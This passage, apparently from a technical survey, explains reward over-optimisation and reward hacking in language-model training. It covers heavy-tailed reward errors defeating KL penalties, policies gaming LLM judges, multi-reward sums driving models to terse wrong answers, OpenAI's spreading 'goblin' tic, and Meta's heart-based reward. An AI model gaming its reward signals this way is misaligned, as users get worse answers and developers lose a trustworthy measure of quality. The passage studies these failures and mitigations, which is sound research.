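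The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that their definition is arguably too strict, since it also counts policies that no training run is likely to reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the initial policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the initial policy. By that standard, the fall from 1 to 0.75 in the worked example is over-optimisation but not yet hacking, because the responses are still better than they were at the start.

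### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward has heavy-tailed errors. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than in any exponential distribution, so enormous errors are rare but still likely enough to matter.

For example, suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³ under the initial policy, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. If the policy learns to produce such a response once in every 1,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 1 point, and the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats. If it instead produces a response with an error above a million once in every million answers, its reward rises by at least as much, and the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats.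 The policy can therefore gain any amount of extra reward with almost no KL penalty, while nearly all users get the same answers as before.

This doesn't work when the errors are light-tailed, with the chance of an error above t equal to e^−t. Large errors are then so rare that making them common enough to add 1 point takes about 1 nat, however large they are. A reward with an upper limit, such as a verifier that returns 0 or 1, also rules out this failure.

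Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. Suppose a reward scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Even though the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses whose errors raised their scores.

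Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. When they searched for text with extreme scores, they found only extremely improbable text with modest rewards. Using the best example in 1% of answers would have increased the divergence from the original model by about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold scores of Gao and colleagues should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the scores fell because the errors depended on quality, so that the most overrated responses also tended to be bad. The example of answers that grow too long is consistent with this explanation.

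### Training against an LLM judge

LLM judges usually score on a fixed scale, which rules out heavy tails but does not prevent over-optimisation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write the next turn of an everyday conversation as a person would. The same model served as the judge, comparing each attempt with the real next turn and awarding up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information. The researchers had checked beforehand that the judge's scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, whose scores correlated above 0.5 with human ratings.

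During training, the judge's score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the policy reasoned before replying, but other measures got worse. The average log-probability that the policy assigned to the real replies, where higher is better, fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it. Two annotators also compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The original model's replies won 36.5% of the time, and those of the judge-trained models never won. A copy trained to imitate the real replies won 47.25% of the time, so a model of this size could do the task.

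The judge-trained policies wrote excessively long replies, reaffirmed details from the conversation, asked needless clarifying questions and repeated recent turns word for word. Some replies offered several alternatives in parentheses, presumably because one of them was likely to match the real turn. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some simpler exploits and added a reward term for length, but the policy learned others.

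*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar problem with DPO and related methods. The formula Gao and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

All the exploits in the dialogue experiment worked less well against Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had not used as the judge in training because of its cost and rate limits. But this comparison favours Claude Opus 4.5, because the policy had learned the exploits against a weaker judge. A policy trained against Claude Opus 4.5 might have found different exploits.

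Studies disagree about whether it helps if the judge reasons before giving a verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used judges with 1.7 billion parameters for training and the larger model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. All the policies eventually scored very high with their own judges. Under the gold standard, the policies trained with non-reasoning judges fell to a very low score, while those trained with reasoning judges peaked higher and fell less.

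In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found roughly the opposite for creative writing. Reasoning judges were more accurate on existing stories, but judges that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge also had different training, so reasoning may not be the cause. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

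The choice of gold standard may explain part of the disagreement, because in both studies the gold standard resembled the judges that did better. The gold judge gpt-oss-120b reasons before it answers, whereas the one in the creative writing study answered directly. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained with direct-answer judges won only 42.

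### When the "human" is a model

Most of these curves show how one model's scores change as a policy is optimised against another model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work used such synthetic set-ups because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the design by arguing that a small model imitating a much larger one resembles a large model imitating people, whose preferences are more complicated still.

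The analogy is weakest where the two models make the same mistakes. A gold model and its proxies often have similar architectures and training data. If both overrate confident guesses, a policy that learns to guess confidently will raise the gold score, and the experiment will record an improvement. The riddle about holes shows how this could happen. With 30,000 samples, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. In one of the creative writing runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line when the policy reached its peak gold score.

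Human comparisons can supply the gold standard without anyone rating new responses. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This method detects errors specific to one half of the data, but it misses any that both halves share, such as a general preference among annotators for long answers.

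When a task has known answers, researchers can measure accuracy directly and don't need a gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO on a proxy reward. The reward climbed, but accuracy on 320 held-out problems fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 problems and from wrong to right on four. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. In a smaller test, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, so any initial improvement must have been brief.

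Direct measurements with people cover much less of the curve. Choi and colleagues used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories to predict how much quality would rise as they gave more weight to high-scoring items. Their formula predicted the gains better than one based on correlation alone, but they checked it only up to a KL of 0.10 nats, less than the 0.19 nats that picking the better of two responses produces. The dialogue experiment optimised much further, and human judges rejected every reply from the over-optimised models, but it had only two annotators and didn't measure their preferences at intermediate stages of optimisation.

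Even a gold model that reproduced annotators' choices perfectly would not capture the gap between those choices and what people actually want. Annotators may, for instance, choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment leaves out this gap and measures only the one between the proxy and the labels. If users value accuracy that annotators cannot fully check, their satisfaction could start to fall while the gold score is still rising.

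## What goes wrong when many rewards are trained together?

Training on several rewards together can cause problems even when each works reasonably well alone. If several rewards score the same response, the model may improve on the easy ones but not on the one that matters most. Training on one task can also change the model's behaviour on others, even if each task has its own reward, because all the tasks update the same parameters.

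### Weighted sums

A common aggregation rule multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results:

R(x, y) = w₁·r₁(x, y) + w₂·r₂(x, y) + …

*OMNI-THINK* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores a maths response by adding a reward for the correct answer to smaller rewards for formatting, one of which gives a quarter of a point for each structural tag present.

The effect of a weight depends on how widely its reward varies. Suppose a verifier returns 0 or 1, and a reward model for charm gives the same responses scores that span six points. With equal weights, the gap between the most and least charming answers counts six times as much as the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. The developer could even this out by giving the reward model a weight of 1/6, but would have to change the weight if the spread changed during training.

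*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers usually find weights by trial and error. A developer who wants summaries under 100 words trains a model, checks the lengths, changes the weight and trains again. Meta tried a range of weights in this way for a reward based on heart reactions. Developers can also train one reward model on mixed data, so that the proportions of the mixture act as weights. Bai and colleagues (2022) used three parts helpfulness data to one part harmlessness data.

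Adding a reward also dilutes the existing ones, which may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery after OpenAI added a thumbs-up reward in 2025.

### Constraints

Instead of a weight, a developer can set a minimum. Dhillon and colleagues train a model on its main task on condition that each additional reward rᵢ averages at least some value bᵢ:

E[rᵢ(x, y)] ≥ bᵢ

The usual method turns each condition into a penalty with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier rises while the average reward is too low and falls towards zero once the condition holds, so the policy then has little or no incentive to increase that reward further. Dhillon and colleagues found this method extremely sensitive to the learning rate, so they instead used a penalty that grows steeply near the limit. With different length limits, one of their models credited Newton with the law of gravitation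 in one short sentence, and another also explained the law.

A condition on an average can hide failures. If 95% of responses must be accurate, a model can meet the condition and still get every question about drug doses wrong, if those questions make up less than 5% of the prompts. A minimum for every response would prevent this, but Dhillon and colleagues consider it difficult to achieve in practice.

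Developers can also use constraints to stop a reward from rising too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) looked for each reward's "proxy point", the value beyond which further increases make responses worse, and then trained the policy to keep each reward near that point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* locates the point for a single reward by training without a KL penalty and plotting the reward against a gold model's scores.

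A reward can have a point past which raising it further makes answers worse. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the correlation between rewards affects where these points lie, which makes them harder to find when a model is trained on several rewards. Suppose a reward for detail and a reward for politeness both tend to rise with length. If the model is trained on the detail reward alone, that reward might be safe to raise to 0.8, when answers are as long as users want. Adding the politeness reward also lengthens the answers, so they might already be too long when the detail reward reaches 0.6. The developer therefore has to search for the limits while training on all the rewards together, and needs a trustworthy measure of quality to find them.

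*The Perfect Blend* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta's Mixture of Judges, which applies constraints to individual responses. Each judge is a program or a language model that checks one requirement, such as that the final answer is correct or that the response doesn't refuse a harmless request. A response that fails a check gets no credit for a high reward-model score. Each task has its own reward model and judges, so the developer doesn't have to find one set of weights that suits chat, maths and code.

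### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO can lose information when rewards are summed. Suppose a policy writes two responses to each prompt, and each response can earn one point for a correct answer and one for correct formatting. On prompt A, one response earns nothing and the other earns only the formatting point, for totals of 0 and 1. On prompt B, one response earns nothing and the other earns both points, for totals of 0 and 2. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both pairs into −1 and +1. The update therefore reinforces the wrong but correctly formatted answer on prompt A as strongly as the fully correct response on prompt B. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls this reward collapse.

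*GDPO* (2026) introduces a method that normalises each reward separately before adding them. On prompt A, formatting contributes −1 and +1, and correctness contributes nothing because neither response is correct. On prompt B, both rewards contribute −1 and +1, so the sums are −2 and +2. A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch, giving ±0.63 for prompt A and ±1.26 for prompt B. A response that is correct and well formatted now gets twice the reinforcement of one that is only well formatted. The rescaling also keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards. When researchers trained a model to use software tools, the method improved both the formatting and correctness rewards more than GRPO did.

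Normalising each reward separately also puts them all on the same scale. Multiplying the formatting reward by 0.1 beforehand has no effect, because the division cancels it. A developer who cares less about formatting has to apply the weight after normalising.

The gains from GDPO can be small. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trained three small models on science questions with several rewards. On GPQA, a set of difficult questions, one model's answers were both correct and properly formatted 8.7% of the time with GDPO and 6.3% with summed rewards. For the other two models, the methods differed by less than one percentage point.

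The paper's own method trains a separate version of the policy for each reward instead of combining the rewards, and trains another version that learns to fail. It then mixes their predictions for each next token, giving the failing version a negative weight. This raised the first model's share to 28.4%, but the other models gained only 2 to 4 points over GDPO. Most of the first model's improvement was in formatting, which rose from 26% to 81%, while accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. Memory and computation also grow with the number of rewards.

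### Why the easier reward wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that symmetric aggregation rules, such as an equally weighted sum, can drive a policy towards the reward that is easiest to earn. They call a rule symmetric if swapping the values of two rewards leaves the result unchanged.

Their proof uses a model with one prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward might be for correctness and the auxiliary reward for brevity. The policy chooses among three actions, which one can picture as writing something useless, guessing the answer, and working it out. Two numbers describe the problem:

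- Compatibility (η) is the chance that a response earns both rewards at once.
- The primary success rate (ρ) is the chance that working it out earns the correctness reward in the remaining cases.

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the useless response gets zero reward, and the other two compare as follows. The last row assumes users value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1.

| | Guessing | Working it out |
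|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 |
| Chance of being short | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of the two rewards | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| True reward | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 | 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.829 |

Guessing earns 0.09 more in summed reward, although working it out is worth more than four times as much to users. For the sum, the general formula for guessing's advantage is:

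(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

This is positive whenever both numbers are below 1. If working it out succeeded in 99% of the remaining cases, guessing would still have an advantage of 0.009, because guessing always earns its point. Li, Woo and colleagues proved that GRPO's average update then drives the probability of guessing towards 1, whatever the initial policy. The theorem covers every symmetric rule that rewards one success more than none and never penalises an additional success.

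In one simulation, the policy initially chose the useless action 50% of the time, guessed 5% of the time and worked it out 45% of the time. Working it out became more common at first because it was far better than the useless action, but guessing then gradually displaced it. The true reward rose and later fell towards 0.19, much as it does when a policy over-optimises a single reward, even though both rewards in this model are accurate.

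Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what users want. Working out the answer is better for them than guessing when ρ times the value of correctness exceeds the value of brevity. In the example, these figures are 0.81 and 0.1. If users valued correctness and brevity equally, guessing would be the right choice. Training favoured guessing because it maximised a sum in which the developer had given the two equal weight, although users cared more about correctness.

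Weighting the rewards by the users' values, 0.9 and 0.1, makes working it out the better action in the table, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the weights on hard prompts. If none of eight responses is correct and four are short, the short ones earn 0.1 and the others 0. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0.05, so the normalised scores are +1 and −1. A brevity weight of 1 would give the same scores, so even a tiny weight on brevity has its full effect on prompts that the policy can't yet solve.

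The theorem concerns an idealised training process with no KL penalty, in which the policy can only choose among fixed actions. A real policy might learn to write solutions that are both short and correct, so the theorem alone doesn't show what happens to language models.

### Tests on mathematics and code

Li, Woo and colleagues trained several models on hard maths problems, using one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response under 200 tokens. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of test problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

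| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length (tokens) | Share of responses short and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| The lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Constraint, adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
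| Each reward normalised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

Every way of combining the rewards except gating produced a model that wrote a bare answer of about nine tokens. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a smaller model trained on the sum of the rewards answered 1 in eight tokens. The same model trained on correctness alone used 205 tokens and reached the correct answer, 4.

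The row for separate normalisation used MO-GRPO, which resembles GDPO but lacks the final rescaling across the batch. The main comparison did not include GDPO itself.

Taking the lower of the two rewards stops a short wrong answer from earning anything, but a long correct answer also earns nothing. In the worked model, guessing the answer and working it out would both earn 0.1 under this rule, so training would not favor working it out.

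Gating pays for brevity only when the answer is correct. With R_P for correctness and R_A for brevity, the reward is:

R = R_P · (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, as in the experiments, a wrong answer of any length gets a reward of 0, a long correct answer gets 0.5 and a short correct answer gets 1. In the worked model, the average reward is 0.1 for guessing and 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505 for working the problem out. Li, Woo and colleagues proved that, in their model, training with the gated reward ends with the policy working the problem out for any positive λ. Qwen3-4B trained with the gated reward solved somewhat fewer problems than the model trained on correctness alone (0.581 against 0.634), but its responses were 44% shorter.

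In another test, the auxiliary reward imitated a faulty grader that gave credit for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. When Qwen3-4B was trained on an equally weighted sum of the two rewards, it always gave negative answers, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. Weighting the main reward 0.9 and the auxiliary reward 0.1 prevented this in Qwen3-4B but not in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which gave nearly 100% negative answers at every auxiliary weight tested from 0.1 to 0.5. A developer who tuned the weights on a small model could therefore get a different result on a larger one.

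The code experiments added a reward for fast programs. Training on an equally weighted sum of the rewards lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.350, and many of its programs were fast but wrong. Training on correctness alone raised pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.593. With gating, pass@4 was 0.595, and the programs ran slightly faster than after training on correctness alone (434 milliseconds on average instead of 486).

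Gating requires choosing one reward to control the others, which the researchers call the anchor. They chose it automatically by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moved the policy least per token, measured by KL divergence. They reasoned that an exploitable reward moves the policy further because it pulls it towards strange behaviour that the original model almost never shows. In tests on the two Qwen models, the auxiliary rewards moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so this method always chose correctness.

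But low policy drift is weak evidence that a reward is trustworthy. A reward that gave every response the same score would cause no drift, so it would rank best by this measure. Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true goal, and that their method doesn't handle cases with several primary goals or none.

The tests covered only mathematics and code, where a program can check the primary goal. For the earlier wedding toast example, the developer would have to decide whether humour, warmth or tact comes first, and a toast that fails at any of them may be useless.

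Li, Woo and colleagues consider the brevity reward reasonable in itself, so they blame the aggregation rule. One could equally blame the brevity reward, since few users care whether a wrong answer is short. Gating in effect replaces it with a reward for brevity in correct answers.

### Changing the weights during training

Yuan, Fan and colleagues had described the same failure a month earlier in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a model on maths with equal weights for accuracy, formatting and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3. The accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, while the formatting and length rewards became nearly perfect.

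They also explain why the policy doesn't recover. Once most responses are short, tidy and wrong, few groups contain a correct response, so GRPO has little to reinforce. The accuracy reward is still part of the sum but hardly affects the updates.

Their remedy recalculates the weights at regular intervals. Each reward's priority score is the product of how far the reward lags behind the others, how unstable it is, and whether it has stopped improving. The weights are proportional to these scores and average 1. If accuracy has a score of 4 while formatting and length each score 1, the weights become 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The theorem in *Multi-Reward Hacking* doesn't apply here, because it assumes the aggregation rule stays the same throughout training.

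The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three maths benchmarks, were:

| | Accuracy | Formatting | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Adaptive weights gave by far the best accuracy, but fixed weights gave a higher average across the three measures. The results favour adaptive weights only if accuracy matters more than the other two measures, which is probably true for people who ask maths questions. By default, the method gives more weight to whichever reward lags, regardless of its importance. In these experiments that happened to be accuracy. If an unimportant reward lagged, the method would give that more weight instead, unless the developer also set priorities by hand, which the method allows.

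Yuan and colleagues also tested their method beyond maths by training the same model to answer questions with citations, using rewards for correctness and citation quality. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, fixed weights raised the citation score from 39.0 to 44.6 but lowered correctness from 22.2 to 18.0. On ASQA, another question set, adaptive weights scored higher than fixed weights on correctness (63.9 against 58.8) and citations (89.6 against 82.8).

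The gains were smaller in open-ended chat, where the rewards were scores from learned reward models. Those scores were more strongly correlated, so raising one was less likely to lower another. Correlated scores may also share errors, which reweighting the scores would not correct.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

A reward can also affect a model's responses to prompts where the reward was never applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

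After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

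Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's instructions told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

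The instructions explained part of this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

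OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But it found that during training, use of the words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. The words remained much rarer in those samples, but the great majority of what users read is generated without the Nerdy prompt.

The habit could then pass from one model to the next through a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so reinforcement learning makes goblins more frequent in the model's training outputs. Developers then reuse some of those outputs as examples for a model to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. This makes the model even more likely to mention goblins, and developers may use its outputs as examples again. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified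 "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that suppressed these mentions.

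The audit is good evidence that the reward favoured goblins, but the 76.2% reflects only the direction of the preference in each dataset, not its size. OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the reward, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from reused data.

OpenAI notes that one "little goblin" could be charming, but the repetition became annoying. A reward that scores one response at a time can't detect that repetition. If mentioning a goblin makes each response slightly more playful, each one gets a higher score, even when the user has read a dozen goblin mentions that week.

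### Interference and transfer between tasks

Spillover can also affect how well a model performs other tasks. To measure this, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on one kind of task, and tested each copy on all four kinds. They also trained one copy on all the tasks together and another on the tasks in sequence.

| Trained on | Maths | General questions | Coding | Creative writing |
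|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| Maths | 56.9 | 37.9 | 29.9 | 74.2 |
| General questions | 55.1 | 51.3 | 30.5 | 63.0 |
| Coding | 55.1 | 40.1 | 36.1 | 71.6 |
| Creative writing | 56.0 | 42.0 | 30.1 | 78.3 |
| All four together | 54.8 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 83.0 |
| All four in sequence | 60.4 | 52.2 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The writing column shows how often the model's answer beat one from an older version of GPT-4, and the other columns show accuracy. Training on general questions alone raised accuracy on them by about 10 points but lowered the creative writing win rate by 11 points. The reward checked only the final answer, so it did nothing to preserve the model's style. These runs also had no KL penalty.

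Training on one task did not always hurt the others. Training on creative writing alone slightly improved every other score. Training on all the tasks together gave a better writing score than training on writing alone, although the maths score ended slightly below where it started. The writing test had only ten questions in each of two categories, and scores in the sequence experiments had a standard deviation of about 2 points. The difference between 83.0 and 84.2 is within that range, while the 11-point loss is well outside it.

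To choose the training order, Li, Zhou and colleagues first measured how much each skill deteriorated when they trained on the others. They then trained the skills that deteriorated least first and the most fragile last, so that less training followed them, starting with coding and maths and ending with creative writing. Training in this order did better on all four skills than training on everything together. Combining the parameters of the four single-task models, by contrast, gave a writing score of only 67.5.

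One suspected cause of the spillover is a change in how predictable the model's word choices are. Training on maths and coding made them more predictable on every kind of task, while training on creative writing made them less predictable. The effect depended more on the training task than on the task tested. Training a model on maths could therefore make its stories less varied. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe their discussion of this as mostly qualitative.

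The paper's stated limitations are the small range of tasks, the tentative account of predictability and the need for a better scheduling method. It does not discuss whether the rewards themselves are imperfect. The closest it comes is a warning, in the description of joint training, that simpler tasks may dominate because GRPO tends towards reward hacking. The writing gains are measured by an LLM judge's preferences, so the experiment does not show whether readers would enjoy the stories more.

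### Easy tasks can crowd out hard ones

Tasks can also compete for influence over the updates. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt when all the responses get the same reward, because each reward's difference from the mean is zero. This happens when a task is so hard that every response fails or so easy that every response succeeds.

Suppose a batch contains 50 prompts from each of two tasks. If all responses to a prompt receive the same reward for 80% of the first task's prompts and 20% of the second's, only 10 prompts from the first task affect the update, compared with 40 from the second. The second task then has four times the influence, even though the developer intended equal shares.

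In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in two ways. They kept sampling until the useful prompts matched the intended shares, and they increased the shares of tasks with low rewards or slow improvement. They measured performance by reward because GRPO's training objective can be zero both when a model fails every prompt and when it solves every prompt.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on three kinds of puzzle, each at three levels of difficulty: reaching a target number by arithmetic, solving logic grids, and inferring a rule from examples. Their method raised accuracy on the worst of the nine tasks by 16 percentage points over ordinary GRPO and by 6 points over DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards prompts whose responses all receive the same reward but doesn't correct the balance between tasks. The setting that most improved the worst task lowered average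 accuracy, so the developer had to choose which to prioritize.

When models were trained on one kind of puzzle at a time, the best sequence reached 41.1% on the weakest task, compared with 46.3% for training on all nine kinds together with the new method. The models trained in sequence tended to forget earlier puzzles, and their results depended on the order. Li, Zhou and colleagues had obtained their best results by training in sequence, but they used different tasks and chose the order to limit forgetting.

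Ramesh and colleagues also tested their method on a 7-billion-parameter model with maths, rule inference and science questions. The model's accuracy on the worst task was 12.6 points higher than with DAPO, and it reached DAPO's final level in about 5.5 hours instead of 13.3.

All these tasks had answers that a program could check, and the researchers leave other kinds of task as an open question. Finding the worst task requires scores that are comparable across tasks. An accuracy of 40% on logic grids is lower than 60% on arithmetic, but a judge's 0.6 for a story may represent better or worse work than either. If stories score low only because the judge is strict, the method will keep shifting training towards writing and optimise harder against that judge.

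## Does training on users' own reactions solve the problem?

If annotators misjudge what users want, developers could learn from the users instead. Users know why they asked, and they often find out whether the answer worked. They judge by their own tastes rather than by written guidelines, and they provide far more reactions than developers could pay annotators to produce. Han, Chen and colleagues made this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) and tested it on Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Positive reactions rose, but the model also began saying goodbye to users who weren't ending the conversation.

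### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

Users of Meta AI can react to a message with a heart, and about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Han and colleagues wanted a user signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to long-term satisfaction, they checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users who hearted a share of messages 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active, after adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts sent. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down the odds were 7% lower.

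These figures are correlations. Users who were already enthusiastic may both give hearts and come back, so a heart doesn't necessarily show that an answer was good. Even if the link were causal, the largest gain in Meta's experiment, which increased the share of messages given a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%, would raise the odds of staying active by only about 0.02%.

The researchers then trained a classifier reward model, built on Llama 3 8B, to predict whether a response would get a heart. They used a million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They raised the share of hearted responses to 10%, about a hundred times the natural rate, to have enough of them to train the model on. The rest counted as negative examples, even though most satisfied users never give a heart.

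Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, whereas a user of Meta AI reacts to a single response. The reward model therefore has to separate the effect of the response on whether the user gives a heart from the effect of the situation. Han and colleagues tested whether single reactions could replace comparisons by randomly keeping one response from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the pairs. But in that test the prompt did not help predict the label, because the better and worse responses to each prompt were equally likely to be kept. Hearts depend strongly on the prompt. A user who has just written a thank-you message is much more likely to give a heart than one who has asked for a tax form, whatever the chatbot replies.

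Given one hearted response and one without a heart from a set of 5,000 later conversations, the reward model would score the hearted one higher about 85% of the time, though some of this may have come from recognising the kind of conversation in which people give hearts. A second test avoided that problem by having ten versions of the chatbot respond to the same 10,000 prompts. The researchers averaged the reward model's scores for each version, and these averages had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate at which live users gave hearts.

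None of those ten versions had learned to earn hearts, so the 0.95 is weak evidence of how accurate the reward model would be once a policy trained against it.

### What the live test found

Han and colleagues trained three copies of Llama 3 70B on three tasks, each with its own prompts and reward model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every copy, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They used a variant of Mixture of Judges, in which the policy wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the best, with a KL penalty. They then randomly assigned real users to one of the three models, with at least a million prompts for each model.

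| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate, roughly 1,100 with the moderate model, and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate model's gain is about 1% to 19%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one user can send many. The aggressive model's gain is much more certain, with an interval of 19% to 37%. Both gains were smaller than the increases in the reward model's average score, which were 18% for the moderate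 model and 33% for the aggressive one.

The researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages are hard to interpret on a scale with no natural zero, but the Bradley–Terry formula can convert the score differences into preference rates. The moderate model's drop of 0.07 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and the aggressive model's drop of 0.25 points raises that to about 56%. Most users would probably not notice the first difference, and the second is still modest. Both estimates are based on a reward model's scores rather than new judgements by annotators.

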